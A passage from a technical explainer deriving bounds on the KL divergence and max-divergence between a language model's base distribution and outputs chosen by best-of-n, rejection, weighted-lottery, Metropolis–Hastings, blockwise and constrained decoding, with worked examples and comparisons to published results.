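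The lower bound on the gap depends on ε, the probability of the highest-scoring output. When nε is large, the gap is at least about log(nε) − 1 and grows like log(nε) as n increases. It grows because the true value levels off near log(1/ε) once the top output appears in almost every pool, while the formula continues to rise as roughly log n − 1. With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the bound is 1.30 nats, nearly all of the gap in the last example.

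These bounds suggest checking whether an output's probability is small compared with 1/n. A long answer to an open question usually has such a low probability that nε is far below 1 for any practical n, so repeats contribute almost nothing to the gap. A one-word answer, a yes/no verdict or a short label can easily have a probability above 1/n, and the formula may then be several times too high.

### Using the winner's probability

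If software can read the probability that P gives to the returned output, it can estimate the divergence more closely. Beirami and colleagues begin with a simple bound. Under best-of-n, an output with probability ε is returned most often if it has the highest score of all, in which case its density ratio is [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε. The average of

log{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}

over returned outputs is therefore at least the KL divergence. This works well when nε is large, but when nε is small it gives about log n, which is almost one nat too high.

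Their proposed estimator removes most of that excess:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] log{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}.

The second term comes from treating the returned output as the highest-scoring one, which covers the ranks from 1 − ε to 1. The first term is the integral from the original derivation over all lower ranks, as if no ties occurred there. d(ε) is close to the best-of-n formula when nε is small and to log(1/ε) when nε is large. It is always at least 0 and at most the best-of-n formula.

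For the toy model with two draws, the estimator gives 0.190, 0.167 or 0.193 nats, depending on whether the procedure returned the worst, middle or best output. Its average over returned outputs is 0.174, between the true value of 0.145 and the formula's 0.193. In the example with two equally likely outputs, the estimator gives 0.499 at four draws, while the true value is 0.459 and the formula gives 0.636. By 16 draws, the estimator matches the true value to three decimal places.

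Beirami and colleagues prove that d(ε) is an upper bound when ε is the probability of the highest-scoring possible output. But software has access only to the winning output, which may not be the highest-scoring one possible. They conjecture that the estimator's average over returned outputs is also an upper bound. Tens of thousands of randomly generated tests support this conjecture, but it can't be the basis for a certificate without a proof.

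The simpler bound can, because it is proved to hold on average and its values always lie between 0 and log n. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the sampling error. With n = 16 and 1,000 returned outputs for one prompt, the true divergence is at most the observed average plus 0.11 nats, with 95% confidence. This is worth doing only when the average is well below the formula's 1.835 nats, which again happens for prompts with highly predictable answers.

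Beirami and colleagues tried their estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, with four prompts from a public set of instructions. The prompts asked the model to turn a sentence about rain into a yes/no question, describe what a computer motherboard does, name the capital of France, and give three tips for staying healthy. In the first run, the score was the log-probability that the model gave to a response, and in the second, shorter responses scored higher.

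For two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", the model's top response had a high probability. The formula was already loose at around 20 draws, while the estimator was considerably lower than the formula and very close to the proved bound. The formula is loose here because selection can raise a high probability only slightly. For example, if a model gives its highest-scoring response 90% of the time, selection can raise that to 100% at most, so the divergence levels off at log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats, whereas the formula gives 2.05 nats for 20 draws.

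All these estimates require the winner's probability under P, so they can't be computed when a model's interface doesn't provide token probabilities. They also miss gaps caused by different outputs with tied scores. With a pass/fail score and texts that almost never repeat, every ε is tiny, so the estimator for best-of-100 returns about 3.62 nats even if only 1% of draws pass and the true value is 2.27 nats. Correcting this would require the total probability of all the tied outputs, which can't be determined from the winner's probability alone.

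### What a given win rate costs

Among n + 1 independent draws from P without ties, each is equally likely to be the best. A fresh draw therefore beats the best of n earlier draws with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower this rate. In the toy model, ties reduce the win rate of best-of-2 from 0.667 to 0.626. With two equally likely outputs, the win rate never exceeds 0.75, because half of all fresh draws match the best output.

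The table extends the earlier comparison between best-of-n and a score threshold to other win rates, again with negligible ties.

| Win rate | Best-of-n: draws | KL | Max-divergence | Threshold: average draws | KL and max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1.31 | 2.20 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.61 | 4.60 | 50 | 3.91 |

At each of these win rates, using the threshold takes about half as many draws on average as keeping the best of n, but gives about 0.3 nats more KL divergence. The difference in KL divergence approaches 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31 nats as the win rate rises.

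The ordering reverses for max-divergence. Best-of-19 can make an output up to 19 times likelier, while the threshold can make it at most ten times likelier. A developer who cares about average drift would therefore prefer best-of-n, and one who worries about the worst single output would prefer the threshold. But using the threshold requires knowing or estimating which score marks the top 10% for each prompt.

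Best-of-n achieves its win rate with almost the smallest possible KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, conclude that it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other procedure can improve on its win rate without a larger KL divergence. Strictly, the optimal distribution weights each rank u in proportion to eᶜᵘ for some constant c, which differs slightly from best-of-n's uⁿ⁻¹. At a 95% win rate, the KL divergence is 1.996 nats for the optimal distribution and 1.997 nats for best-of-19.

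When scores are continuous, best-of-n maximises the average logarithm of the output's rank for a given KL divergence from the base distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that it also maximises the average score only if the score is that logarithm, apart from a shift and a change of scale. In a discrete version of this case with d equally likely outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d², and is about 0.00002 nats for ten draws and 100 outputs.

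Gui and colleagues also train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that each request needs only one draw. The formula does not cover such a model, because the structural argument applies to actual selection among draws from P. The trained model's outputs come from new weights that only approximate the selected distribution.

### Published curves of reward against KL divergence

Researchers often compare ways of optimising a model by plotting average reward against KL divergence from the base model. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, they can estimate the divergence from the token probabilities of the trained and original models. For best-of-n, they have generally used the formula. The true divergence is never higher than the formula's value, so the best-of-n points on these plots are either correctly placed or too far to the right.

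Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published curves conservative. Best-of-n achieves its reward at no more than the stated divergence, so its advantage over other methods is at least as large as the plots show. For example, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and correcting the formula could only widen that difference.

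The error has the opposite effect on estimates of how far optimisation can safely go. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising against an imperfect reward model first raised and then lowered the reward they treated as the true one. If the formula overstates the divergence, the decline begins at a smaller divergence than the plot shows. A developer could therefore go too far by using the peak's position in nats as a safe limit for a method whose divergence is measured exactly.

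The size of the error depends on the prompts. Gao and colleagues used a broad range of instructions and up to 60,000 draws. At 60,000 draws, the formula is at least one nat too high for any prompt whose highest-scoring response has a probability above about one in 8,000. Short factual answers could easily exceed that probability, though long answers would rarely reach it.

Their main empirical result does not depend on the correction. They fitted the true reward from best-of-n with the equation R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the formula's value, using data up to 1,000 draws, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000 draws. The formula is a fixed function of n, so the fitted equation still correctly relates reward to the number of draws, whatever the true divergence is.

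The square root has a theoretical basis. Mroueh shows that if the scores of ordinary draws have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then best-of-n can raise the average score by at most

σ √(2[log n − (n − 1)/n]).

For normally distributed scores with σ = 1 and n = 100, this limit is 2.69, and the actual increase is 2.51. The older textbook bound, √(2 log n), gives 3.03. If the score is limited to a few values, or the answers to a prompt are highly predictable, replacing the formula in this expression with the true KL divergence gives a smaller upper limit on what further draws can achieve.

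## Any other way of choosing among the draws

Much software selects outputs by methods other than retrying until a test passes or keeping the top scorer of a fixed pool. A program may stop early once a draft looks good enough, hold a vote among several judges, or ask a language model to compare candidates in pairs. In all of these cases, if the procedure examines K draws from the base distribution P and returns one of them, each output is at most E[K] times as likely as it is under P, where E[K] is the average of K.

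### When the number of draws varies

Let Y₁, Y₂, … be independent draws from P. The procedure decides whether to examine another draw using only the draws it has already seen and any coin flips of its own. For a set A of outputs, the selected distribution Q satisfies

Q(A) = Σₖ Pr(the procedure returns draw k, and Yₖ is in A) ≤ Σₖ Pr(K ≥ k, and Yₖ is in A),

because the procedure must examine draw k before it can return it. The decision to examine draw k comes before the procedure sees Yₖ, so the two events in the last sum are independent. Each term is therefore Pr(K ≥ k) × P(A). The probabilities Pr(K ≥ k) add up to E[K], which gives

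Q(A) ≤ E[K] × P(A).

Taking A to be a single output shows that the max-divergence is at most log E[K].

*On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (Goc and Flamich, 2024) proves this for procedures that return the last draw they examine, and then extends it. The paper describes the theorem as a stronger form of an asymptotic result by Liu and Verdú (2018). Flamich's doctoral thesis, *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2024), has a version for procedures that may return an earlier draw. This work concerns data compression, where a sender picks one item from a random list that the receiver also holds, and transmits its position. Researchers there use the inequality in the opposite direction, to limit the number of draws from below. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) states that the average number of draws is at least the largest density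 ratio of the distribution being imitated.

The earlier bounds are special cases. Best-of-n always examines n draws, which gives log n. Retrying until an output passes takes 1/p draws on average, which gives log(1/p). The only slack in the proof comes from draws the procedure examines but doesn't return. The bound is therefore exact for any output the procedure always returns after examining it, such as a passing output under retrying.

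The bound is more useful for mixed procedures, such as a program that stops at the first draft that scores in the top 10% and returns the best of 16 if none does. This program examines (1 − 0.9¹⁶)/0.1 ≈ 8.15 drafts on average, so its max-divergence is at most log 8.15 ≈ 2.10 nats, compared with 2.77 for best-of-16. The max-divergence equals this bound because the program returns every top-10% draft it examines.

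Software can estimate E[K] for a prompt by counting draws, without recording scores or probabilities. If 1,000 runs of this program average 8.15 draws, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average below 8.73 with 95% confidence, and the max-divergence below 2.17 nats. The count must include every draw the program examined. A server that generates 100 drafts in parallel and returns the best has K = 100, even though the winner's average position in the list is 50.5.

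An occasional long search can make log E[K] a loose bound on the KL divergence. Suppose a program returns its first draw 99% of the time, regardless of what it is, and otherwise keeps drawing until it finds an output from a set of probability one in a million. E[K] is about 10,000, so the bound is 9.21 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.082 nats. For procedures that return the last draw they examine, Goc and Flamich prove that the KL divergence is also at most the entropy of K, which is the average of −log Pr(K = k) over the distribution of K. In this example the entropy is 0.204 nats.

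### Why best-of-n is the worst case

When the number of draws is fixed, the KL divergence has a tighter upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound holds for best-of-n and for every other selection rule that returns one of n independent draws from P, including rules that compare candidates with each other, act at random, or use complete knowledge of P.

Kurennoy and colleagues supply the starting point. The returned output can belong to a set A only if at least one of the n draws does, and it must belong to A if all of them do. Therefore

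P(A)ⁿ ≤ Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))ⁿ.

Best-of-n reaches the upper limit whenever A consists of the top outputs in its ranking. The rest of the derivation shows that no rule can have a larger KL divergence than one that reaches this limit at every level of the ranking.

We place the outputs along the interval from 0 to 1 in decreasing order of density ratio, giving each a length equal to its probability under P. Let g(t) be the density ratio at position t, and G(t) the area under g from 0 to t. When t is a boundary between two outputs, the outputs to its left have total probability t under P and G(t) under Q, so Kurennoy and colleagues' inequality gives G(t) ≤ B(t), where B(t) = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. Between boundaries, G is linear and B is concave, so G(t) ≤ B(t) there too.

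B is the area under b(t) = n(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the density ratio of best-of-n without ties, read from the best rank to the worst. Because x log x is a convex function,

b log b − g log g ≥ (1 + log g)(b − g).

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The areas under b and g are both 1, so the right-hand side reduces to the integral of (b − g) log g. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ (B − G) d(log g). It cannot be negative, because B is at least G and log g never rises along the interval. (The lower limit P(A)ⁿ keeps log g finite.) The result is

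KL(Q‖P) = ∫ g log g dt ≤ ∫ b log b dt = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Mathematicians call this relation between b and g majorisation. The argument works for any convex function in place of x log x, so Mroueh's limits on total variation, chi-squared and Rényi divergence for best-of-n also apply to every selection rule.

The theorem also covers preferences that no score can represent, where the derivation for best-of-n does not apply. In the toy model with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, suppose a judge prefers the best output to the middle one, the middle to the worst, and the worst to the best. With two draws, the judge's choices give Q = (0.15, 0.72, 0.13) and a KL divergence of 0.061 nats, well under the limit of 0.193. Any rule for two draws from this model that ignores their order is a mixture of eight deterministic rules, six of which follow a ranking. The largest KL divergence among the eight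 is 0.156 nats, from the rule that ranks the middle output first and the best output last.

The theorem also covers the program that stops early at a top-10% draft. The program could have drawn all 16 drafts in advance and ignored any after the one it chose, so its KL divergence is at most 1.835 nats. The true value is 1.756. Without a cap on the number of draws, the reduction of almost one nat disappears. Retrying until a draft passes gives a KL divergence of exactly log E[K], where K is the number of draws, so no bound based only on the average number of draws can be tighter.

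### Draws that depend on each other

Software sometimes spreads its candidates out to avoid near-duplicates, which means they are no longer independent. If each candidate taken alone still has distribution P, the tighter formula can fail, but log n still bounds both divergences, because the probability that at least one of the n draws lies in A is at most nP(A).

Suppose we divide the score ranking into n parts of equal probability under P, draw one output at random from each part, and shuffle the results. Assuming no scores tie, each candidate is equally likely to come from any part, so its distribution is P. But the best candidate always comes from the top part and is equally likely to fall anywhere within it. Its density ratio to P is n in that part and zero elsewhere, so its KL divergence and max-divergence from P are both exactly log n. With two such draws, the KL divergence is 0.693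 nats, compared with 0.193 for independent draws.

Dependence also invalidates the bound based on the average number of draws. Suppose a program receives two candidates in random order, one from each half of the ranking, and returns the first if it is in the top half and the second otherwise. It examines 1.5 candidates on average, but it makes each top-half output twice as likely because it always returns one of them. Developers who use dependent draws should therefore count the maximum number of candidates, which is two here.

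### Choosing by weighted lottery

Best-of-n always trusts the score, even when two candidates are nearly level. Soft best-of-n instead holds a lottery among the n candidates, in which candidate i wins with probability

λᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ),

where rᵢ is its score and β sets how strongly the lottery favours high scores. At β = 0 the result is an ordinary draw from P, and as β grows the procedure approaches best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that with β fixed and n increasing, the output approaches the tilted distribution T, which is proportional to P(y)exp(βr(y)). T has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from P, but sampling from it directly is usually impractical. For scores between 0 and 1, KL(T‖Q) is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. The paper also claims that this rate of 1/n cannot be improved, but Kurennoy and colleagues refute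 the claim with a two-output example in which the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

The distance from P is a separate matter. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log { n / [1 + (n − 1)exp(−β)] }.

A candidate is most likely to be chosen when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, and its probability is then 1/[1 + (n − 1)exp(−β)]. The density ratio is n times an average probability of being chosen, so the right-hand side bounds the max-divergence as well as the KL divergence. As β grows, the bound tends to log n, which is looser than the KL limit for an arbitrary rule. With 16 draws, Aminian and colleagues' KL bound is tighter than that limit only when β is below about 2.27.

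Phan and colleagues improve on this by taking the scores into account. Their bound from the selection weights, the average of Σ λᵢ log(nλᵢ), is never larger than Aminian and colleagues'. They also prove that the lottery's output is never further from P in KL divergence than T is, and that their bound exceeds KL(T‖P) by less than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15 nats.

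The table compares the bounds for a pass/fail score that 1% of draws pass, with β = 5.

| | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.24 | 2.02 |
| Average from the selection weights | 0.32 | 2.04 |
| KL divergence of T from P | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Limit for any rule, log n − (n − 1)/n | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Aminian and colleagues' bound | 2.68 | 4.86 |

The average from the weights is by far the tightest bound for 16 draws, but developers have to estimate it by running the lottery on many pools. In Phan and colleagues' tests, averaging 16 pools was usually enough to stay above the true divergence. A certificate needs more pools, and with n = 16 and 1,000 pools, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.10 nats to the estimate at 95% confidence.

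Phan and colleagues also tested four ways of assigning scores to the same eight outputs. The divergence was small when high scores went to outputs already likely under P, and much larger when they went to rare ones. Aminian and colleagues' bound was the same in all four cases because it depends only on n, β and the range of the scores.

### Metropolis–Hastings chains

Metropolis–Hastings is a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. In the version considered here, the chain starts with one draw from P and repeatedly proposes a fresh one. Each draw has a weight, such as exp(βr). The chain always moves to a proposal with a higher weight than its current draw. It moves to a proposal with a lower weight with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. After n draws, counting the first, it returns its current draw.

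The chain returns one of n independent draws from P, however complicated its path, so the KL divergence of its output distribution from P is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Kurennoy and colleagues ran chains of up to 17 draws to correct a decoder that combines two specialised models. The distribution of the corrected outputs is therefore at most 1.89 nats from the decoder's.

*Uniform Race* describes a way to get the same output distribution without a chain. The software divides each candidate's weight by a separate random number between 0 and 1 and returns the candidate with the largest result. It can therefore generate all the candidates in parallel.

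The max-divergence of the chain has a simple exact form. Let c be the largest density ratio of T relative to P. Evaluating Kurennoy and colleagues' formula for the chain's output at the highest weight gives a density ratio of

c[1 − (1 − 1/c)ⁿ].

This is also the largest density ratio for up to n retries of a test with pass probability 1/c, and it never exceeds c or n. In the example from the table, c is about 60, so a chain of 16 draws makes a passing output 14.1 times as likely as it is under P. The chain's output has a KL divergence from P of 0.252 nats, compared with 0.236 for the lottery and 0.272 for best-of-16. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the chain's output is always at least as close to T as the lottery's, though in this example it is also slightly further from P.

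Stopping a chain early because of what it has found can leave its output distribution further from T than P is. In one of their examples, P gives two outputs probability 1/2 each, and T gives them 1/3 and 2/3. A chain that stops immediately if its first draw is the output with the lower weight, and otherwise makes one update, returns that output with probability 5/8. The bound from counting draws still holds, since the chain uses 1.5 draws on average and the largest density ratio is 1.25.

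### Close in KL divergence but out of reach

A limit on the number of draws implies a limit on KL divergence, but not the reverse. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how many draws from P a selection rule needs in order to approximate a given target to within total variation distance ε. A rule that chooses among n draws cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it is under P, so it cannot match a target probability higher than that.

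They use this to construct difficult targets. For any ε up to 1/4 and any δ above about 0.31 nats, there is a base distribution and a target, with KL divergence at most δ, for which every selection rule needs at least

½ exp(δ/(2ε))

draws. With δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 11,000. They also prove that a number of draws exponential in the KL divergence divided by ε is always enough, so the exponential dependence is unavoidable in general but no worse than that.

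For example, suppose an event has probability one in a million under P and 10% under the target, while everything else keeps its relative probabilities. The target's KL divergence from P is 1.06 nats, slightly less than the 1.09 nats that the formula gives for best-of-7. But best-of-7 can raise the event's probability to at most seven in a million. To bring the output within 0.05 of the target, a rule must raise that probability to at least 5%, which takes more than 51,000 draws.

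Targets with a bounded density ratio are easier to imitate. If no output is more than C times as likely under the target as under P, *Uniform Race* gives a method whose worst-case error with n draws is (1 − 1/C)ⁿ and shows that no method can do better. For C = 1,000, about 3,000 draws reduce this error to 0.05.

Long outputs are harder to imitate because small differences accumulate. In the earlier decoder example, where a branch has probability 5/8 instead of the intended 1/2, the intended distribution has a KL divergence of 0.032 nats from the decoder's. Over 1,000 independent choices of this kind, the divergence is 32 nats. Kurennoy and colleagues' analysis of long outputs implies that even with e³² draws, roughly 10¹⁴, the best selection rule would still have a total variation error of about one half.

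### Candidates from outside the base distribution

Suppose a developer replaces one of eight draws from P with a draw from a second model, R. For any set A, Q(A) is then at most 7P(A) + R(A). If R makes some output 100 times as likely as P does, the bound on the density ratio rises from 8 to 107, and the max-divergence bound rises from 2.08 to 4.67 nats. If R can produce an output that P never produces, no finite bound exists.

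The same problem arises when a model rewrites a draft after seeing a judge's comments, or when a Metropolis–Hastings chain edits its current output instead of proposing a fresh one. In both cases, the new output can't be counted as another draw from P.

Merging candidates is not selection either. If a model reads eight drafts and combines their best parts, the result may be a text that is very unlikely under P. A fixed editing step, such as a spelling corrector applied to every output, is less of a problem because, by the data processing inequality, the bound still holds between the edited outputs and edited draws from P.

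Some services choose among hidden drafts before returning a response, and those drafts also count as draws. If a service returns the best of 16 and a customer keeps the best of eight responses, the customer is choosing among 128 draws from the underlying model, and the limit on the KL divergence is 3.86 nats. Adding the separate limits for 16 and eight draws gives only 3.04 nats, which is too low when the service and the customer use the same score and ties are negligible.

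## Selecting at every step of an output

Best-of-n finishes every draft before choosing one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced blockwise best-of-n, which selects as the output grows. It draws n candidate blocks of a fixed length, such as 16 tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and draws the next n candidates as continuations of it. It stops when the block it keeps contains the model's end-of-text marker.

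The scores come from a prefix scorer, a network that predicts the average final reward if the base model continued from that point without selection. Users see the first words after one block instead of waiting for n complete drafts. The method also needs fewer candidates. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded a small Google model for writing longer replies, six candidates per block gave about the same reply length and KL divergence as best-of-50.

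### Adding up the blocks

Let T be the number of blocks in the returned output. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(Q‖P) ≤ E[T] × [log n − (n − 1)/n],

where the average of T is over outputs drawn from the selected distribution Q.

The proof applies the chain rule block by block. Once the earlier blocks are fixed, the n candidates for block t are independent draws from the base model's distribution over the next block, so the single-block limit, log n − (n − 1)/n, holds for any earlier blocks. Outputs that ended before block t contribute nothing, so the term for block t is at most Pr(T ≥ t) times the limit. The probabilities Pr(T ≥ t) add up to E[T], so the total is at most E[T] times the limit.

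Averaging T over the base distribution P instead can give a false bound, because selection may change output length. Suppose each block ends the output with probability 1/2 under P, and the scorer gives higher scores to blocks that continue it. With four candidates, the output ends only when all four contain the end marker, which has probability 1/16. The average number of blocks therefore rises from 2 to 16. If scores depend only on whether a block ends the output, the true KL divergence is 16 × 0.459 ≈ 7.35 nats. The theorem gives a bound of 10.2 nats, but using the base model's average of two blocks would give 1.27 nats, which is below the true divergence.

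The density ratio of a whole output is the product of the ratios of its blocks, each of which is at most n. If no output has more than m blocks, the max-divergence is therefore at most m log n. The average number of blocks is not enough to bound the max-divergence. In the example above, the number of blocks has no limit and every extra block multiplies the density ratio by 15/8, so the max-divergence is infinite.

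The theorem also holds for other ways of choosing a block, because the single-block limit covers every rule that returns one of n independent draws. Different blocks can use different rules, and a rule can depend on everything written so far.

The limits can be added here because each selection acts on a different part of the output. Mudgal and colleagues also add 2.5 nats for a fine-tuned model's divergence from its base to 2.5 nats for blockwise selection from the fine-tuned model. The chain rule does not justify this sum because both changes affect the same tokens. The true total could exceed this sum, as it did when the service and the customer each selected among responses.

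### Why the number of draws is a poor measure

Selecting among four candidates for each of ten blocks takes 40 block draws. The KL divergence can then reach 10 × 0.636 = 6.36 nats, and the density ratio can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million. Best-of-40 on whole outputs has limits of 2.71 nats and a density ratio of 40. The blockwise procedure generates as much text as four whole outputs, for which best-of-4 has a limit of 0.64 nats. Whole-output selection would need about 1,575 candidates before its limit reached 6.36 nats.

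Ten choices among four candidates can have such a large effect because each choice multiplies the number of possible outputs by four. If the blocks are independent and each has its own score, the procedure finds the best of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) outputs that could be assembled from the 40 blocks. These outputs share blocks, so they aren't a million independent draws, for which the limit would be 12.9 nats.

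*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares selecting among whole outputs with selecting each symbol separately. In its simplified model, an output consists of m independent symbols, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the output's reward is the average of these rewards. An average over many symbols is rarely far from its mean, so selecting among whole outputs to raise it by ε takes a number of draws that grows exponentially with mε². Selecting each symbol separately takes a number of candidates per symbol that doesn't depend on m.

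Suppose an output is a sequence of 100 fair coin flips and the reward is the share of heads. Keeping the better of two flips at each position takes 200 flips and gives 75% heads on average. Only about one in 3.5 million sequences has at least 75 heads, so finding one by selecting among whole sequences takes roughly 350 million flips.

The two methods differ much less in KL divergence than in computation. Selecting each flip gives a divergence of 13.1 nats, the minimum for any distribution that averages 75% heads, while the limit for best-of-3.5-million is 14.1 nats. The paper shows that in this model the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence is the same for selecting symbols and selecting whole sequences. Selecting at every step can therefore produce a large divergence with little computation, but it doesn't lower the minimum divergence needed for a given reward.

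In real text, however, tokens depend on each other, and the quality of the whole is rarely the average quality of its tokens. Symbol-level selection also has to score every symbol, which takes a lot of compute when the scorer is itself a large model.

### Bounds and rewards for 16-token blocks

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses blockwise selection to make a model's replies both helpful and harmless. The procedure predicts both rewards for each candidate block, puts more weight on the objective that is doing worse, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum. Because the weights depend on the candidates, a block can beat a rival in one pool and lose to it in another. Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed score, but the limit for arbitrary selection rules covers this case.

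The base model was Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, and replies had at most 256 tokens. The table gives the reward on whichever objective did worse and the paper's upper bounds on KL divergence.

| Candidates per block | KL bound, 16-token blocks | Reward | KL bound, 256-token blocks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.13 | 1.94 | 0.74 |
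| 16 | 27.73 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 0.80 |

Dividing the bounds for 16-token blocks by the single-block formula gives an average of about 15 blocks per reply, close to the maximum of 16. The bounds for 256-token blocks look too high. A reply of at most 256 tokens fits in one block, so the bound for 16 candidates should be 1.84 nats, not 3.02. The difference could come from counting one extra token in replies that reach the limit, which would add a second block.

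Selecting among short blocks gives high rewards with few candidates. Four candidates per 16-token block gave a reward of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for choosing among 16 whole replies. But selecting among whole replies gave a higher reward for a given bound. It reached 0.80 with a bound of 1.84 nats, while two candidates per short block gave 0.68 with a bound of 2.87 nats.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, and replies were compared by the lower of these two scores. Despite its high bound, the procedure with 16 candidates per short block beat the base model on 59.1% of prompts. Choosing among 16 whole replies by the lower of the two rewards beat the base model on 52.6%. Mudgal and colleagues had restricted their analysis to divergences below 10 nats because models show clear signs of overfitting beyond that level. The procedure's true divergence may be much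 lower than its bound of 27.73 nats, so the bound does not show that it exceeded 10 nats.

Son and colleagues also trained a model on replies from the blockwise procedure and measured its KL divergence from the base model at 8.48 nats. The trained model's reward was 1.00. The procedure reached that reward with between four and eight candidates, and the bound is 9.43 nats for four and 18.11 for eight. This suggests that the bounds are somewhat loose, though the trained model only imitates the procedure and may reach the same reward in a different way.

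The guarantee for individual replies is very weak. With 16 blocks and 16 candidates per block, the max-divergence bound is 16 log 16 ≈ 44.4 nats, which allows some replies to become about 10¹⁹ times as likely as under the base distribution.

### When the bound is loose

The theorem's bound increases by the same amount for every block, but predictable blocks, like predictable whole answers, add little to the actual divergence from the base distribution. If the highest-scoring block has probability 0.95, it contributes at most log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats. Closing brackets, set phrases and the second halves of long names are similarly predictable.

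Software that can read token probabilities can take this into account. The earlier bound, the average of log{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε} where ε is the winner's probability, applies to each block, and the results can be added by the chain rule. Suppose that in eight of ten blocks, a boilerplate continuation has probability 0.95 and also scores highest, while the other two blocks are unpredictable. With four candidates per block, the bounds add up to 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 1.39 ≈ 3.18 nats, half the theorem's 6.36. The true divergence is about 1.68 nats.

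Shorter blocks are more predictable, so the theorem's bound becomes looser as blocks shrink. With 16 candidates for every token of a 256-token reply, the bound is 470 nats. Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence, but they used these upper bounds as the divergence for blockwise selection. Some of the apparent disadvantage of small blocks may therefore come from the looseness of the bound.

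Scores that barely separate the candidates can also make the bound loose, but only for some selection rules. Ties and random noise in the scores reduce the divergence, as they do for whole outputs. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a consistent difference in the sixth decimal place has the same effect as a large one. Early in a reply, a prefix scorer may predict nearly equal rewards for every candidate and rank them by its own consistent errors. Selection then adds the full divergence without improving the reply. Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorers matched human preferences on about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that scored complete replies.

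Soft best-of-n, the weighted lottery, avoids this problem. Aminian and colleagues' bound for it shrinks towards zero as the scores get closer together. If the scores of four candidates, multiplied by β, differ by at most 0.1, the bound is 0.07 nats per block, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4.

### Testing each step or the whole output

Pass/fail tests can also act on partial outputs. A program that needs valid JSON, a common data format, can reject any token that makes the text invalid and draw again. Software usually gets the same result by masking, which sets the probabilities of invalid tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, report that OpenAI's developer interface uses this kind of constrained decoding.

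Let αₜ be the probability that the base model gives to valid tokens at step t, after the tokens already chosen. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that the density ratio of a returned output is 1/(α₁α₂⋯α_T), where T is now the number of tokens, and that

KL(Q‖P) = E[Σ log(1/αₜ)],

with the average over returned outputs. Retrying whole outputs instead gives log(1/p), where p is the chance that a complete draw passes. That is the minimum for outputs that always pass, so testing each step can match it but never beat it.

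The difference can be large. Suppose the first block is a or b with equal chance, and the second block passes with probability 0.01 after a and always after b. One program keeps the first block and retries only the second, while another retries the whole output.

| | Retry the second block | Retry the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Returned outputs that begin with a | 50% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 2.30 | 0.68 |
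| Max-divergence | 4.61 | 0.68 |
| Average block draws | 51.5 | 4.0 |

The program that retries only the second block cannot replace a bad first block. Half the time the first block is a, and the program redraws the second block until it finds one of the rare continuations that pass, each of which becomes 100 times as likely as under P. Retrying whole outputs usually discards a and starts again. The example also shows that the bound from the average number of draws, log E[K], does not apply to block draws, because the max-divergence is 4.61 nats, which exceeds log 51.5 = 3.94 nats.

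The two methods return the same distribution when α₁α₂⋯α_T is the same for every passing output. For instance, if each step of a 20-step output passes with probability 1/2 regardless of what came before, both give 20 log 2 ≈ 13.9 nats. On average, retrying each step then takes 40 step draws, while retrying whole outputs takes about a million outputs. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe the general form of this gap, in which the density ratio at each step may never exceed 2 while the ratio for an output of H steps reaches 2ᴴ.

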